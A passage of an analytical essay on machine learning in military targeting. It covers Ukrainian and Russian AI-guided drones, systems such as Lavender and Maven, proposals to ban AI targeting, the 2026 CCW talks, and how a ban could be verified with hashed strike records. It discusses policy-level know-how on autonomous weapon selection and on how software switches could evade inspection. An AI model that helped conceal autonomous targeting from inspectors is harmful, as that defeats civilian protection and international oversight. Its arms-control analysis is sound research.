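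Ukraine seems closer to the third row than the second. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), Azhnyuk said Ukraine would make over 7 million FPV drones in 2026. Most of this growth doesn't depend on machine learning, since cheap parts and demand from the front would have raised production anyway. But guidance reduces the skill a pilot needs. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so more soldiers can fly them.

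Better accuracy protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them. In 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians for months, killing almost 150. The operators had live video, so they could see whom they were attacking. Guidance that kept working despite jamming would have helped them hit more people.

### A chosen tank and any matching vehicle

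When a pilot picks a tank and software flies the drone for the last 500 metres, the pilot has looked at that particular tank seconds before impact. The main risks don't depend on whether the software can recognise a tank. The lock may jump to something else, or a civilian may walk up after the link has failed and nobody can call off the attack.

When software picks any matching object in an area, the risk to civilians depends heavily on what else is there. Suppose a model recognises 45% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. If 95 of the 100 vehicles near the front are military, about 0.2% of those it selects are civilian. On a supply road where only five of 100 vehicles are military, the share is 46%. An operator who watched the video and rejected nine out of ten wrong selections would reduce that to 8%. The same base-rate problem affects Lavender, and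 it matters here because Ukraine's drones have attacked lorries on roads that soldiers share with civilians.

Correctly identifying a target may not settle whether attacking it is lawful. The Ukrainian guidance kit ZIR can identify infantry, civilian cars and minivans, among other targets, but a car's shape doesn't show who is driving it. Infantry can also surrender, as a Russian soldier near Bakhmut did in 2023 by gesturing at a Ukrainian drone's camera. The drone's pilot then led him to Ukrainian lines.

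Nobody could have seen such a gesture in a test that Ukraine reportedly carried out in the same region in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent out ten drones with no video link to attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his claim that piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed. These accounts don't explain what the other drones hit, or how anyone would have known if they had hit a civilian.

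Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous final targeting of people, although officials have talked to drone makers about relaxing the rules. A spokesperson for Brave1, the government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL in June that a human always authorises strikes. Weeks later, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The spokesperson may have been referring only to regular operations, not tests.

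### What a ban on machine learning would cover

When a person picks the tank and the drone only guides itself onto it, the evidence supports only the residual-risk reading of the Sisyphean objection, and that reading applies to every weapon. Erosion is limited because the tracker follows whatever the pilot marked, whether or not it has stripes. The evidence also counts against the net-harm reading, at least where guidance replaces steering by ordinary pilots and the force doesn't use it to make many more attacks.

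The Sisyphean objection has more support when a drone can select any object that matches its target profile. Each change of paint or road can make earlier test results unreliable, eroding the progress made through testing. Such drones could plausibly do more harm than piloted ones on a road full of civilian traffic, but this is much less likely on a stretch of front that civilians have left. The Zaporizhzhia strike can't show which kind of drone does more harm, because nobody knows what Russia would have done with a piloted one.

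A ban on all machine learning in targeting would cover both lock-on guidance and target selection within an area if both rely on trained models, as The Fourth Law's guidance does. But it might not cover a tracker that uses hand-written rules. The US Maverick missile, in service since 1972, could lock on to a target that the pilot had picked on a television screen, without machine learning. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover selection within an area but not most lock-on guidance, depending on how a treaty defined such weapons.

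The broader ban would also cover drones that protect cities. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry described new interceptors for shooting down Russia's Shahed attack drones in June 2026. An operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor then carries out much of the attack by itself. Its target has nobody on board, so a recognition error is less likely to kill anyone than the same error by a drone attacking targets on a road, although falling wreckage can still kill people. If a ban removed these interceptors and their replacements stopped fewer Shaheds, more civilians would probably die.

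## Proposals to prohibit machine learning in targeting

A ban could cover everything from drone guidance to the software that ranks a headquarters' target list, or only a small part of that range. Four texts from 2026 set different limits and give different reasons for them.

The broadest proposal is the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which the digital-rights group Access Now issued in June. It calls on states to stop using AI tools in targeting altogether. Its signatories are 137 organisations, including Amnesty International, and 165 individuals, including dozens of Google employees. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot of the group Article 36, calls for a narrower measure, a halt to AI systems that recommend targets until states agree on rules for them.

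The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) covers only autonomous weapons. It calls for a treaty that would ban unpredictable ones and those that target people, and restrict the rest. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic examines agents built on large language models. She concludes that some of them have no justifiable place in the kill chain, the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it. She thinks a ban is unrealistic, so she doesn't recommend one.

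| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What it would leave | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now and co-signatories | AI tools in targeting, and companies' sales of software that generates targets | No end date | Other military decision software, once people can control it | Speed and scale turn human review into a formality |
| Article 36 | AI systems that generate or recommend targets | Until international rules exist | AI that doesn't point to targets | A decision to kill needs human judgement and respect for dignity |
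| ICRC | Autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people | Permanently | Other autonomous weapons, within limits | Harm to civilians, legal doubts, and machines deciding who dies |
| Davidovic | Nothing, though she judges some agents unfit | The foreseeable future | Other agents and other kinds of AI | Human judgement no longer explains the strike |

### What each proposal would cover

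The next table applies the first three proposals to the kinds of system described so far. Some entries are interpretations because the texts define their terms loosely.

| System | Joint statement | Article 36 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, which rates people | Stopped | Stopped | Not covered |
| Maven, when it recommends targets | Stopped | Stopped | Not covered |
| Software that only rechecks old target records | Probably stopped | Probably allowed | Not covered |
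| A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot picked | Probably stopped | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A drone that picks vehicles in an area | Stopped | Separate proposal | Restricted, or banned if unpredictable |
| A drone that picks people | Stopped | Separate proposal | Banned |

The systems in the first three rows are decision support, and the ICRC's treaty would not affect them. It would not have stopped the army from using Lavender's lists or the US planners from using Maven before the Minab strike. Davidovic's conclusion would apply to Maven only where a language-model agent gathers and interprets the intelligence behind a target.

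Campaigners sometimes blur this difference. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the international coalition Stop Killer Robots, cites reports linking military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza as grounds for a treaty on autonomous weapons. But the best-known systems in those two wars recommended targets to people, so the treaty would not ban them.

The joint statement has the opposite problem, because its signatories make no exception for software that checks a target list for mistakes, although such software might have caught the outdated record of the school. They also ask more of companies than of states. They say companies should refuse contracts with forces that may be violating international law, and should stop selling target-generation systems and tools that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

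For the weapons it would restrict rather than ban, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. These resemble the limits on place and time that can keep harm low even when a model is poor. The ICRC therefore accepts that governance can work for some autonomous weapons, and wants to ban those for which it thinks governance would fail.

### A halt and a ban rest on different assumptions

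A halt until rules exist makes sense only if rules could make the software acceptable. Moyes and Guyot propose rules under which AI systems would never be the primary basis for a decision to kill, people could refuse the use of their personal data, and states would disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results. They criticize current practice harshly, but they don't share the view that governance must fail.

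One proposed rule, which would let people refuse to have their data used for targeting, would amount to a permanent ban on some systems. Lavender, for example, reportedly drew on data about most of Gaza's population. Under such a rule, fighters would refuse first, and no army will ask an enemy population for its consent. Software like Lavender could therefore hardly return after the halt ended.

Supporters of a permanent ban may believe that no safeguard will ever be enough. They may also believe that using machine learning in targeting is wrong however well the safeguards work. Better testing would not answer that second objection, so supporters who hold it don't have to take a view on whether governance could work.

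The joint statement could be read as calling for either a permanent ban or a temporary one. Its demand that states stop using AI in targeting has no end date, and the only demand with an "until" concerns software for other military decisions. But the signatories argue in the present tense. They reject the idea that technical fixes can prevent the harm "at present", and write that language models used to generate targets "arguably cannot" allow enough respect for the law.

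This vagueness probably helped organisations that disagree about the long term to sign the same text. Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots signed it, though each asks for less elsewhere. Schwarz also signed it. In her 2024 article, she had asked only for more attention to when armed forces should do without AI.

A temporary halt can also last a long time. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called on states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework. They still have not agreed on one. Because no general halt took effect, the delay has favoured the states that want these weapons. A halt in force would have given those states a reason to agree on rules quickly.

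### When nobody can put a limit on the risk

Some supporters of a ban argue from uncertainty. The users of an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike, and the ICRC thinks AI makes this uncertainty much worse. The joint statement quotes Anthropic's view that the most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It argues that armed forces should not take the risk if nobody can say how bad the errors might be.

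An invented example shows what this argument assumes. Analysts working by hand are wrong in 10% of their nominations. A model is wrong in 4% where conditions resemble its tests, but in a new region the figure might be 30%. If q is the chance of that bad case, then:

**expected error = 4% × (1 − q) + 30% × q**

The result is below 10% if q is less than about 23%. A commander who goes by expected harm would use the model if the bad case seemed less likely than that, while one who goes by the worst case would refuse to use it if q were above zero.

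The second commander looks too cautious if q is known to be tiny. But q depends on places nobody has photographed and on opponents trying to make the model fail, so the first commander may be relying on a guess.

This disagreement shrinks as the evidence improves. If tests on labelled images from the new region put the error between 2% and 6%, both commanders would use the model. Better accuracy in familiar conditions isn't enough, because cutting the 4% error there to 1% would still leave a possible 30% error in the new region.

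If an unmeasured risk is a reason to stop using machine learning in targeting, it also counts against manual targeting, unless there is good reason to think that human errors stay within limits. The Pentagon doesn't publish how often its analysts' target records are wrong, and the error in the Minab record went uncorrected through several reviews. Critics can expect worse surprises from models, because every copy repeats the same mistake, but this doesn't establish how often people make mistakes.

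A ban on "unpredictable" weapons also has to specify what users must be able to predict. A crew that sends a drone to a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships can't predict which ship it will hit, but can predict that the target will be lawful. On a road with buses and army lorries, the crew can predict neither. Uncertainty about whether the target will be lawful endangers civilians. A treaty that also banned uncertainty about which lawful target will be hit would prohibit some weapons that pose little danger to them.

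The joint statement's signatories write that they are concerned not only about malfunctions but also about how these systems change military operations. Greater accuracy alone can't remove this second concern, because a more accurate model can still lead to more wrongful strikes if it produces many more nominations, as in the earlier comparison of manual and assisted targeting. A cap on nominations would address this concern just as well as a ban would, if commanders kept to it.

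### When a machine selects a person

Other supporters of a ban would object even if the software never made a mistake. Cordula Droege, who heads the ICRC's work on international law, believes that letting machines target people crosses a moral line that nobody may cross, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). Moyes and Guyot object to treating large numbers of people as objects to be processed. On this view, whoever decides to kill someone owes that person some thought, even if the person is a fighter who may lawfully be killed.

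Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that killing people with artillery is no more respectful. Gunners who shell a trench usually know nothing about the individual soldiers in it. So the objection has to depend on whether someone decided that the people in that trench could be attacked, not on whether anyone considered each of them individually. When a drone searches a district for anyone who matches a profile, its operators have approved the profile and the district, but nobody has decided that the person it finds could be attacked. Whether this difference justifies a ban is a moral question that testing the software can't settle.

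This argument can still hold if the software is more accurate than people, but acting on it would then lead to more wrongful strikes. If a force made 1,000 strikes either way, with 10% of them wrong without the software and 4% with it, refusing the software would mean 60 more wrongful strikes. Many of the people the rule is meant to respect would presumably prefer the lower chance of being killed by mistake. Someone can still defend the rule, just as many people oppose torture even where it might save lives, but they have to openly accept the 60 extra wrongful strikes and can't rely on the software being inaccurate.

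The ICRC's distinction between people and objects depends on the risk argument as well as on dignity. A tank has a crew, so a drone that selects tanks also kills people nobody chose. Dignity alone doesn't clearly explain why that is more acceptable than targeting people directly. The risk argument does, because a tank is recognisable as a tank whoever is inside, while a person's legal status may depend on what they do for an armed group or whether they are trying to surrender.

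The dignity argument also does not seem limited to autonomous weapons. If it is wrong for a machine to select a person as a target, an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the person is male does little to correct that wrong. Moyes and Guyot similarly argue that target recommendations and autonomous weapons both threaten a body of law that depends on people making morally serious decisions.

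### Who can explain the strike

Davidovic's argument is about responsibility. She considers agents that take an instruction in ordinary language, break it into steps, choose their own sources, remember earlier results and decide when to consult a person. In her example, a commander thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks which. An agent could search all the sensor data, find that three cameras recorded a patch of blue like the hostage's clothing, and name the most likely truck. Older software could do this only if its developers had foreseen the question.

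Armed forces want agents that can decide what to look for, which sensors to trust and when there is enough evidence, but Davidovic thinks these abilities push human judgement aside. An agent's memory also makes it harder to check, since it may treat two similar situations differently because of something it recorded hours before. The operator can't easily tell whether the agent was using earlier information or made a mistake.

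She requires, at minimum, that human judgement form part of an ordinary explanation of why a force struck one target and not another. This doesn't require a person at every step, but a person's final approval may not be enough. She compares the person approving a strike to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the video that proved the man's alibi. The officer's omission explains the charge far better than the prosecutor's signature does.

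She also considers two other points at which people might exercise judgement. The first is during the agent's development and testing, which she thinks is too far from the strike because the agent keeps revising its plan as conditions change. The second is while monitoring the agent in use, but it handles so much data that the monitor would have to be another AI system. The person in charge would then be judging the monitor's performance instead of the evidence about the target.

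The prosecutor example is persuasive partly because the officer withheld something decisive. Commanders have always depended on what their intelligence staff chose to show them, and often the staff chose well. But an analyst, unlike a machine learning system, can be questioned and held responsible for that choice. Davidovic's minimum therefore concerns who can answer for a strike, and a force could meet it while hitting the wrong target. The false label at Minab would probably meet it, since people wrote and approved the record.

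A highly accurate agent would weaken only part of her argument. She lists four reasons that scholars and officials have given for requiring human judgement: safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. Accuracy helps with safety but does little for the other three.

Her recommendations are milder than her conclusion. Because companies and armed forces already use such agents, or plan to, she proposes new testing methods, safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She warns that insisting on nominal human approval distracts from these measures. The political difficulty of a ban is a good reason to prepare a second-best policy, but it doesn't make the ban wrong. She leaves open whether states should adopt one in an ideal world.

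### Objections to a ban

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that there was no convincing case for new prohibitions because international humanitarian law already applies to weapons that use AI. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record. The ICRC agrees that the law already restricts autonomous weapons but thinks it leaves questions open. With new rules, developers would also know what to design for, which could save them costly changes later. Austria's delegate feared that without new rules each state would interpret the law in its own way.

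Russia's objection is more convincing for Minab than for Lavender. The UN's fact-finding mission concluded that US forces had broken an existing duty to verify the target at Minab, so a new prohibition would have added little. For systems like Lavender, the law lets each army set its own rating threshold and minimum review time, usually in secret.

Another objection is that a ban would prohibit harmless software. The term "AI tools" in targeting could include a program that translates intercepted calls or marks hospitals on a map. Wood and colleagues complained about this vagueness. India's delegate raised a related concern in September, asking that future rules not stigmatise new technologies or hold back legitimate research.

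Supporters can reply by defining the prohibited software by its function, as Article 36 does when it singles out systems that generate, identify or recommend targets. Narrower definitions have their own weakness, because an army can describe its software as something else. The IDF calls Lavender "simply a database". A rule against using AI as the "primary basis" for a strike would allow a similar defence, since an officer can nearly always point to another document in the target's folder.

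A narrower ban could exempt software that can only remove targets from a list. Such software wouldn't increase the number of strikes, but it would still need testing in case staff relied on it too much.

Opponents also warn that a ban would deprive civilians of the benefits of more precise weapons. Article 36 answers that "imagined benefits" in hypothetical scenarios should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars. The ICRC similarly points to the devastation in today's most technologically advanced conflicts. Both are right that those who promise these benefits should produce measurements. But the fact that a war involved AI doesn't show how much of the devastation AI caused.

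Interceptors already protect Ukrainian cities from drones, so how much protection civilians would lose under a ban depends on its scope. The ICRC's ban would not rule out these interceptors, since they attack other drones, while the joint statement contains no clear exception for them.

Rivals who ignore a ban would gain an advantage over those who keep to it. This objection is strongest against proposals that one country or company would carry out alone. When Anthropic insisted on limits, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other suppliers. A treaty would at least set the same rule for everyone. As a precedent, the ICRC cites the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to in 1995, before such weapons had spread. But blinding lasers offer much less military advantage than faster targeting does, which weakens the precedent.

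States with strong armies may still have a selfish reason to agree to a ban. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A treaty would lower this risk mainly by reducing how many of these weapons states make and sell. It would do less to stop groups that assemble drones from civilian parts, and any version would need a way to check that states comply.

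### What states have agreed so far

Diplomats discuss decision support and autonomous weapons in separate forums. In June 2026 states held the first UN exchange on military AI as a whole, but it was not a negotiation. Moyes and Guyot consider the international discussions of military AI so far broadly permissive. Talks on autonomous weapons are much further along, because the parties to the CCW have discussed them for more than a decade.

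A group of CCW experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement. It adopted its report by consensus in early September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply.

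Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. It therefore gives less support to both arguments for a ban, since the first four terms matter most to people worried about unbounded risk and ethical considerations matter most to people worried about dignity. The experts also removed references to design and development. Some of the idea of predictability remains, though. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the measures still require that the anticipated effects of such weapons can be understood.

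The transcript of that meeting also records what the major powers wanted next:

- Russia saw large advantages in autonomous weapons, including for compliance with the law. It accepted human control as important but wanted each state to choose its form.
- The United States praised the new description of autonomous weapons and the passages on human judgement. It wanted several more years to work out how existing law applies, with states voluntarily sharing their practice.
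- China supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.
- India wanted enough time for further deliberation, and warned against parallel sets of rules.
- Britain called for a new mandate that could win broad support, without asking for a binding treaty.
- France was open to negotiating an instrument but ready to accept less in order to reach consensus.

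Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle anything. Panama suggested that if states merely repeated the old mandate, they should cut the meetings to at most five days.

In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to A News. Stop Killer Robots recorded 156 votes for a similar resolution the year before. Fewer states support firmer demands. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. By November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A vote for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to very little, so fewer than 163 states would probably sign a strict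 treaty.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Several formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles, chiefly because they opposed a binding result.

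The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on the last day. They agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the text quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They chose that verb deliberately. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color describes the outcome as formal negotiations, which goes further than the wording the delegates accepted.

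The new mandate lets the experts recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, so the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the way to a binding treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both the hope and the disappointment are reasonable, because states have for the first time given CCW experts a deadline for producing an instrument on these weapons, but the governments that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

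Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly, for example, can act by majority vote. In September, Russia, India, South Africa and South Korea spoke against moving the work or splitting it between forums. Even South Africa, which wants negotiations, fears that competing processes would deepen the divisions between states. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but the military powers whose systems cause the most concern would probably not join.

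Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained after the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". If drones need an update every six to 12 weeks, an estimate Schwarz cites, they will go through roughly nine to 17 updates in two years. Such frequent updates are a serious problem for rules about reliability, which depend on how a particular version performs. They matter less for a rule that no weapon may select people as targets, because an update doesn't change what the rule forbids. But the experts' mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so even a binding protocol with that rule would not stop armies from using software like Lavender to draw up a list of targets for a person to approve.

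## Whether a ban could be verified and kept

A rule that no weapon may select people as targets would not need rewriting after each software update. But states would still have to obey it and check whether others did. If bans also weaken over time, the Sisyphean objection counts against prohibition as well as regulation. Two earlier bans, on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, give some idea of how much work it takes to maintain a ban.

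### What the mine ban achieved

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. It came into force in 1999, and by 2014 campaigners against autonomous weapons were citing it as a model, according to *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

The Mine Ban Treaty's clearest effect is on stockpiles. In *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports that 94 parties have destroyed all their antipersonnel mines, more than 55 million in total. Fewer states also produce them. More than 50 once did, and the campaign now lists 12 states outside the treaty that make or acquire them or have not ruled out doing so.

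The effect on casualties is harder to measure. The campaign's yearly count of deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. It has since risen, reaching 6,929 in 2025, the third yearly rise in a row, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). The count includes unexploded shells, home-made mines and mines that armies laid decades ago, so it doesn't isolate the treaty's effect.

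Half of the 2025 casualties were in two countries that never joined the mine ban, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). This fits the view that the ban protects people where governments keep it, although governments that expected to need mines were also less likely to join. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 states still outside it.

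### Five members leave

No state had ever left the treaty until five European states gave notice in 2025.

| State | Gave notice | Left | What its armed forces had said before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No current need to leave (December 2024) |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Against leaving, since other weapons work better (January 2024) |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | |
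| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Mines are not a critical capability (2022) |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for one. Poland now intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Together, these equal about 29% of all the mines the 94 states destroyed.

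So the mine ban needs upkeep too. Its supporters have to keep arguing for it because governments change their minds. But nobody has to keep working out what the treaty forbids, because a mine that explodes under a footstep is the same thing it was in 1997. Regulators of machine learning have to repeat their tests as software and battlefields change. Keeping governments persuaded may not be any easier than repeating tests, since Estonia and Latvia left the treaty although their own commanders had recently seen no need to.

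### Why the ban on blinding lasers has held

In October 1995, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. China, Russia and the United States have all joined it. The protocol has no inspectors and no procedure for investigating a violation. Even so, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann list it among rules that states regularly respect without any compliance measures (*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, 2013).

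The ban on blinding lasers came before anyone had large stocks to destroy, although a Chinese company was already advertising such a weapon in 1995 and the US Army cancelled one of its own that year. Few armies had anything to lose by agreeing, because a rifle stops a soldier at least as well as a blinding laser does, and the protocol still allowed the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Armies also had a selfish reason to agree, because their own soldiers would have been the victims. Large-scale secret use would have been hard to hide from the doctors who treated those soldiers.

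The protocol on blinding lasers depends on what a laser is designed for, which an inspector cannot measure. A laser meant only to dazzle can also blind someone at close range. The rule has survived because hardly anyone wants to exploit this vagueness. The protocol is therefore weak evidence that a ban would hold for software that armies do want.

### The same drone with different software

A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot picked may carry the same camera, computer and even model as a drone that searches an area for its own target. Gubrud and Altmann warned that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A workstation displaying satellite images also looks the same whether or not a model has ranked them.

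The mine ban deals with a similar problem. A Claymore mine is legal if a soldier fires it by remote control and illegal if a tripwire sets it off. But an investigator can see a tripwire, and a state can modify its Claymores so that they no longer accept one. Software is much easier to change back. A small image detector might be 20 megabytes, so inspectors could check 1,000 drones and find nothing, and technicians could load the detector onto all of them by the next day.

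To prove that a force has no machine learning software for targeting, inspectors would have to search every computer it owns. No army would allow this, because the search would also reveal how its weapons work and how to defeat them. Gubrud and Altmann call such proof "virtually impossible".

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast verifying a ban on military AI with verifying a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has found a comparable measurement for AI.

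They see a closer parallel in the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Biological research is spread across many companies and laboratories, and most of it has peaceful uses, so states have never agreed on a way to verify that ban. The Soviet Union helped create the ban and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it.

### A sealed record of each order

Since nobody can prove that a drone lacks an autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann propose that states keep proof that a person ordered each strike. Their method has six steps:

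1. The operator's console saves the video that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software runs this record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one bit of the file changes the string.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the string and the time of the order. The state keeps the record itself.
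4. A second glass box on the weapon logs when it fired and receives the string from the console.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation copy the strings at regular visits.
6. If a strike looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record, hashes it and compares the result with its own copy.

With a common 256-bit hash, an altered record has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of matching. A match therefore shows that nobody has changed the record since the order, and the two times show whether the order came before the shot. The video would also reveal an operator who approved a target after two seconds. But the record covers only the moments before the order, so it would not explain how the target got onto the screen. It also can't rule out that someone fed the console false video, or that the force has other weapons without glass boxes.

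The proposal suits large drones that return to base. A glass box on one of Ukraine's small attack drones would explode with it, so inspectors would have to rely on the consoles. A console would hold a complete record if the pilot locked on to a lorry before losing the link, but no record of anyone choosing the lorry if the drone found it by itself afterwards. The missing record would be suspicious, but the state could answer that enemy fire had destroyed the console, which would often be true near the front.

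Suppose that inspectors could demand the records of a random share a of all strikes, and that every violation they examined came to light. If a force made n autonomous strikes, the chance of catching at least one would be:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − a)^n**

If inspectors examined a random 1% of strikes, they would have about a 10% chance of catching a force that made ten autonomous strikes. The chance would rise to 63% for 100 strikes and 95% for 300. Gubrud and Altmann would allow requests only where evidence already supports a suspicion, which could work better or worse than random checks. The calculation still supports their claim in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that inspections and national intelligence would reveal large violations. A trial of ten drones, like the one Ukraine reportedly carried out in 2024, would probably escape detection.

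### Inspections, wreckage and visible limits

Inspectors who reach the site of a strike can usually establish what the weapon hit and what type it was, but they can't tell from the damage how someone chose the target. At Minab, a UN mission could conclude that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, but the public still doesn't know how much Maven contributed to the error.

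Wreckage can reveal more, such as the missing antennas and unencrypted code that investigators reported after the Zaporizhzhia strike. But even the complete code would not show which mode a drone was using when it struck, and encryption would hide the code. A mine is far better evidence because its pressure plate alone makes it a violation.

States could instead limit things that outsiders can see. Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, since such vehicles have no room for a crew. The ban would also take away the drones that Ukraine depends on. A milder rule could require every armed drone to carry a working radio or cable link. The drones in Zaporizhzhia would have broken that rule whatever their software did. States would need to exempt cruise missiles that fly to fixed coordinates, and finding an antenna on a drone wouldn't prove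 that anyone had used it. Limits on computers would be harder to enforce, because the Russian drones used a cheap type sold for civilian robots.

A drone's behaviour also gives some clues. One that keeps turning towards a moving lorry under heavy jamming is probably steering itself, but an observer can't tell whether a pilot picked the lorry first. Gubrud and Altmann expected states to need extensive tests of autonomous weapons, which would be hard to hide. This was reasonable in 2013, but small companies now develop such drones during a war and test them at the front.

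### What AI researchers might add

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, want AI researchers to help develop the missing verification tools. States would first have to agree which parts of a military AI system others may inspect, such as its code, training data, logs or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers would then look for ways to check those parts without exposing military secrets. Such checks could reveal that a declared model recognises people in addition to tanks, but not that a state has a second, undeclared model.

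Fujimoto and Benz also propose monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI, though they present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Monitoring works best for very large models, which need data centres that are hard to hide. It would miss a drone's image detector, which can be trained on a single good graphics card. Armed forces can also adapt a large model that a company trained for civilians, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and monitoring would then show no military training run.

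Their main concerns are nuclear escalation and deceptive models, and they concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now, states could build confidence by voluntarily telling each other about their military AI, though each would reveal only what it chose to share.

### Software that only recommends

Verification is weakest for systems like Lavender and Maven, because they run on ordinary computers in guarded buildings and leave no evidence in the wreckage. If a pilot attacks a house because Lavender flagged the man inside, a glass box would record a human order, and the strike would pass verification.

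Gubrud and Altmann set a stricter standard than their method can verify. They want commanders to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". That would rule out nearly all recommendation software, and perhaps many ordinary sensors, which process data before anyone sees it. But a record of an order cannot establish what the commander relied on. The pace of a campaign cannot establish it either, because a rich military could have spent several years drawing up a long target list by hand.

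Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from insiders, such as the officers who described Lavender. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations, and this duty would protect such sources if courts upheld it. States with a free press would then be easier to check than others, and their governments would know this when deciding whether to sign.

A treaty could prohibit recommendation software, but other states could not confidently verify compliance. A rule requiring every target file to include recent evidence that did not come from the software might work better. A court or parliamentary committee could then check the file after a wrongful strike, as long as the state gave it access.

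### An imperfect ban and imperfect regulation

A fair comparison between a ban and regulation assumes that some forces will disobey either one. Critics of a ban sometimes assume that states would break a ban but follow regulation, and supporters can make the opposite mistake.

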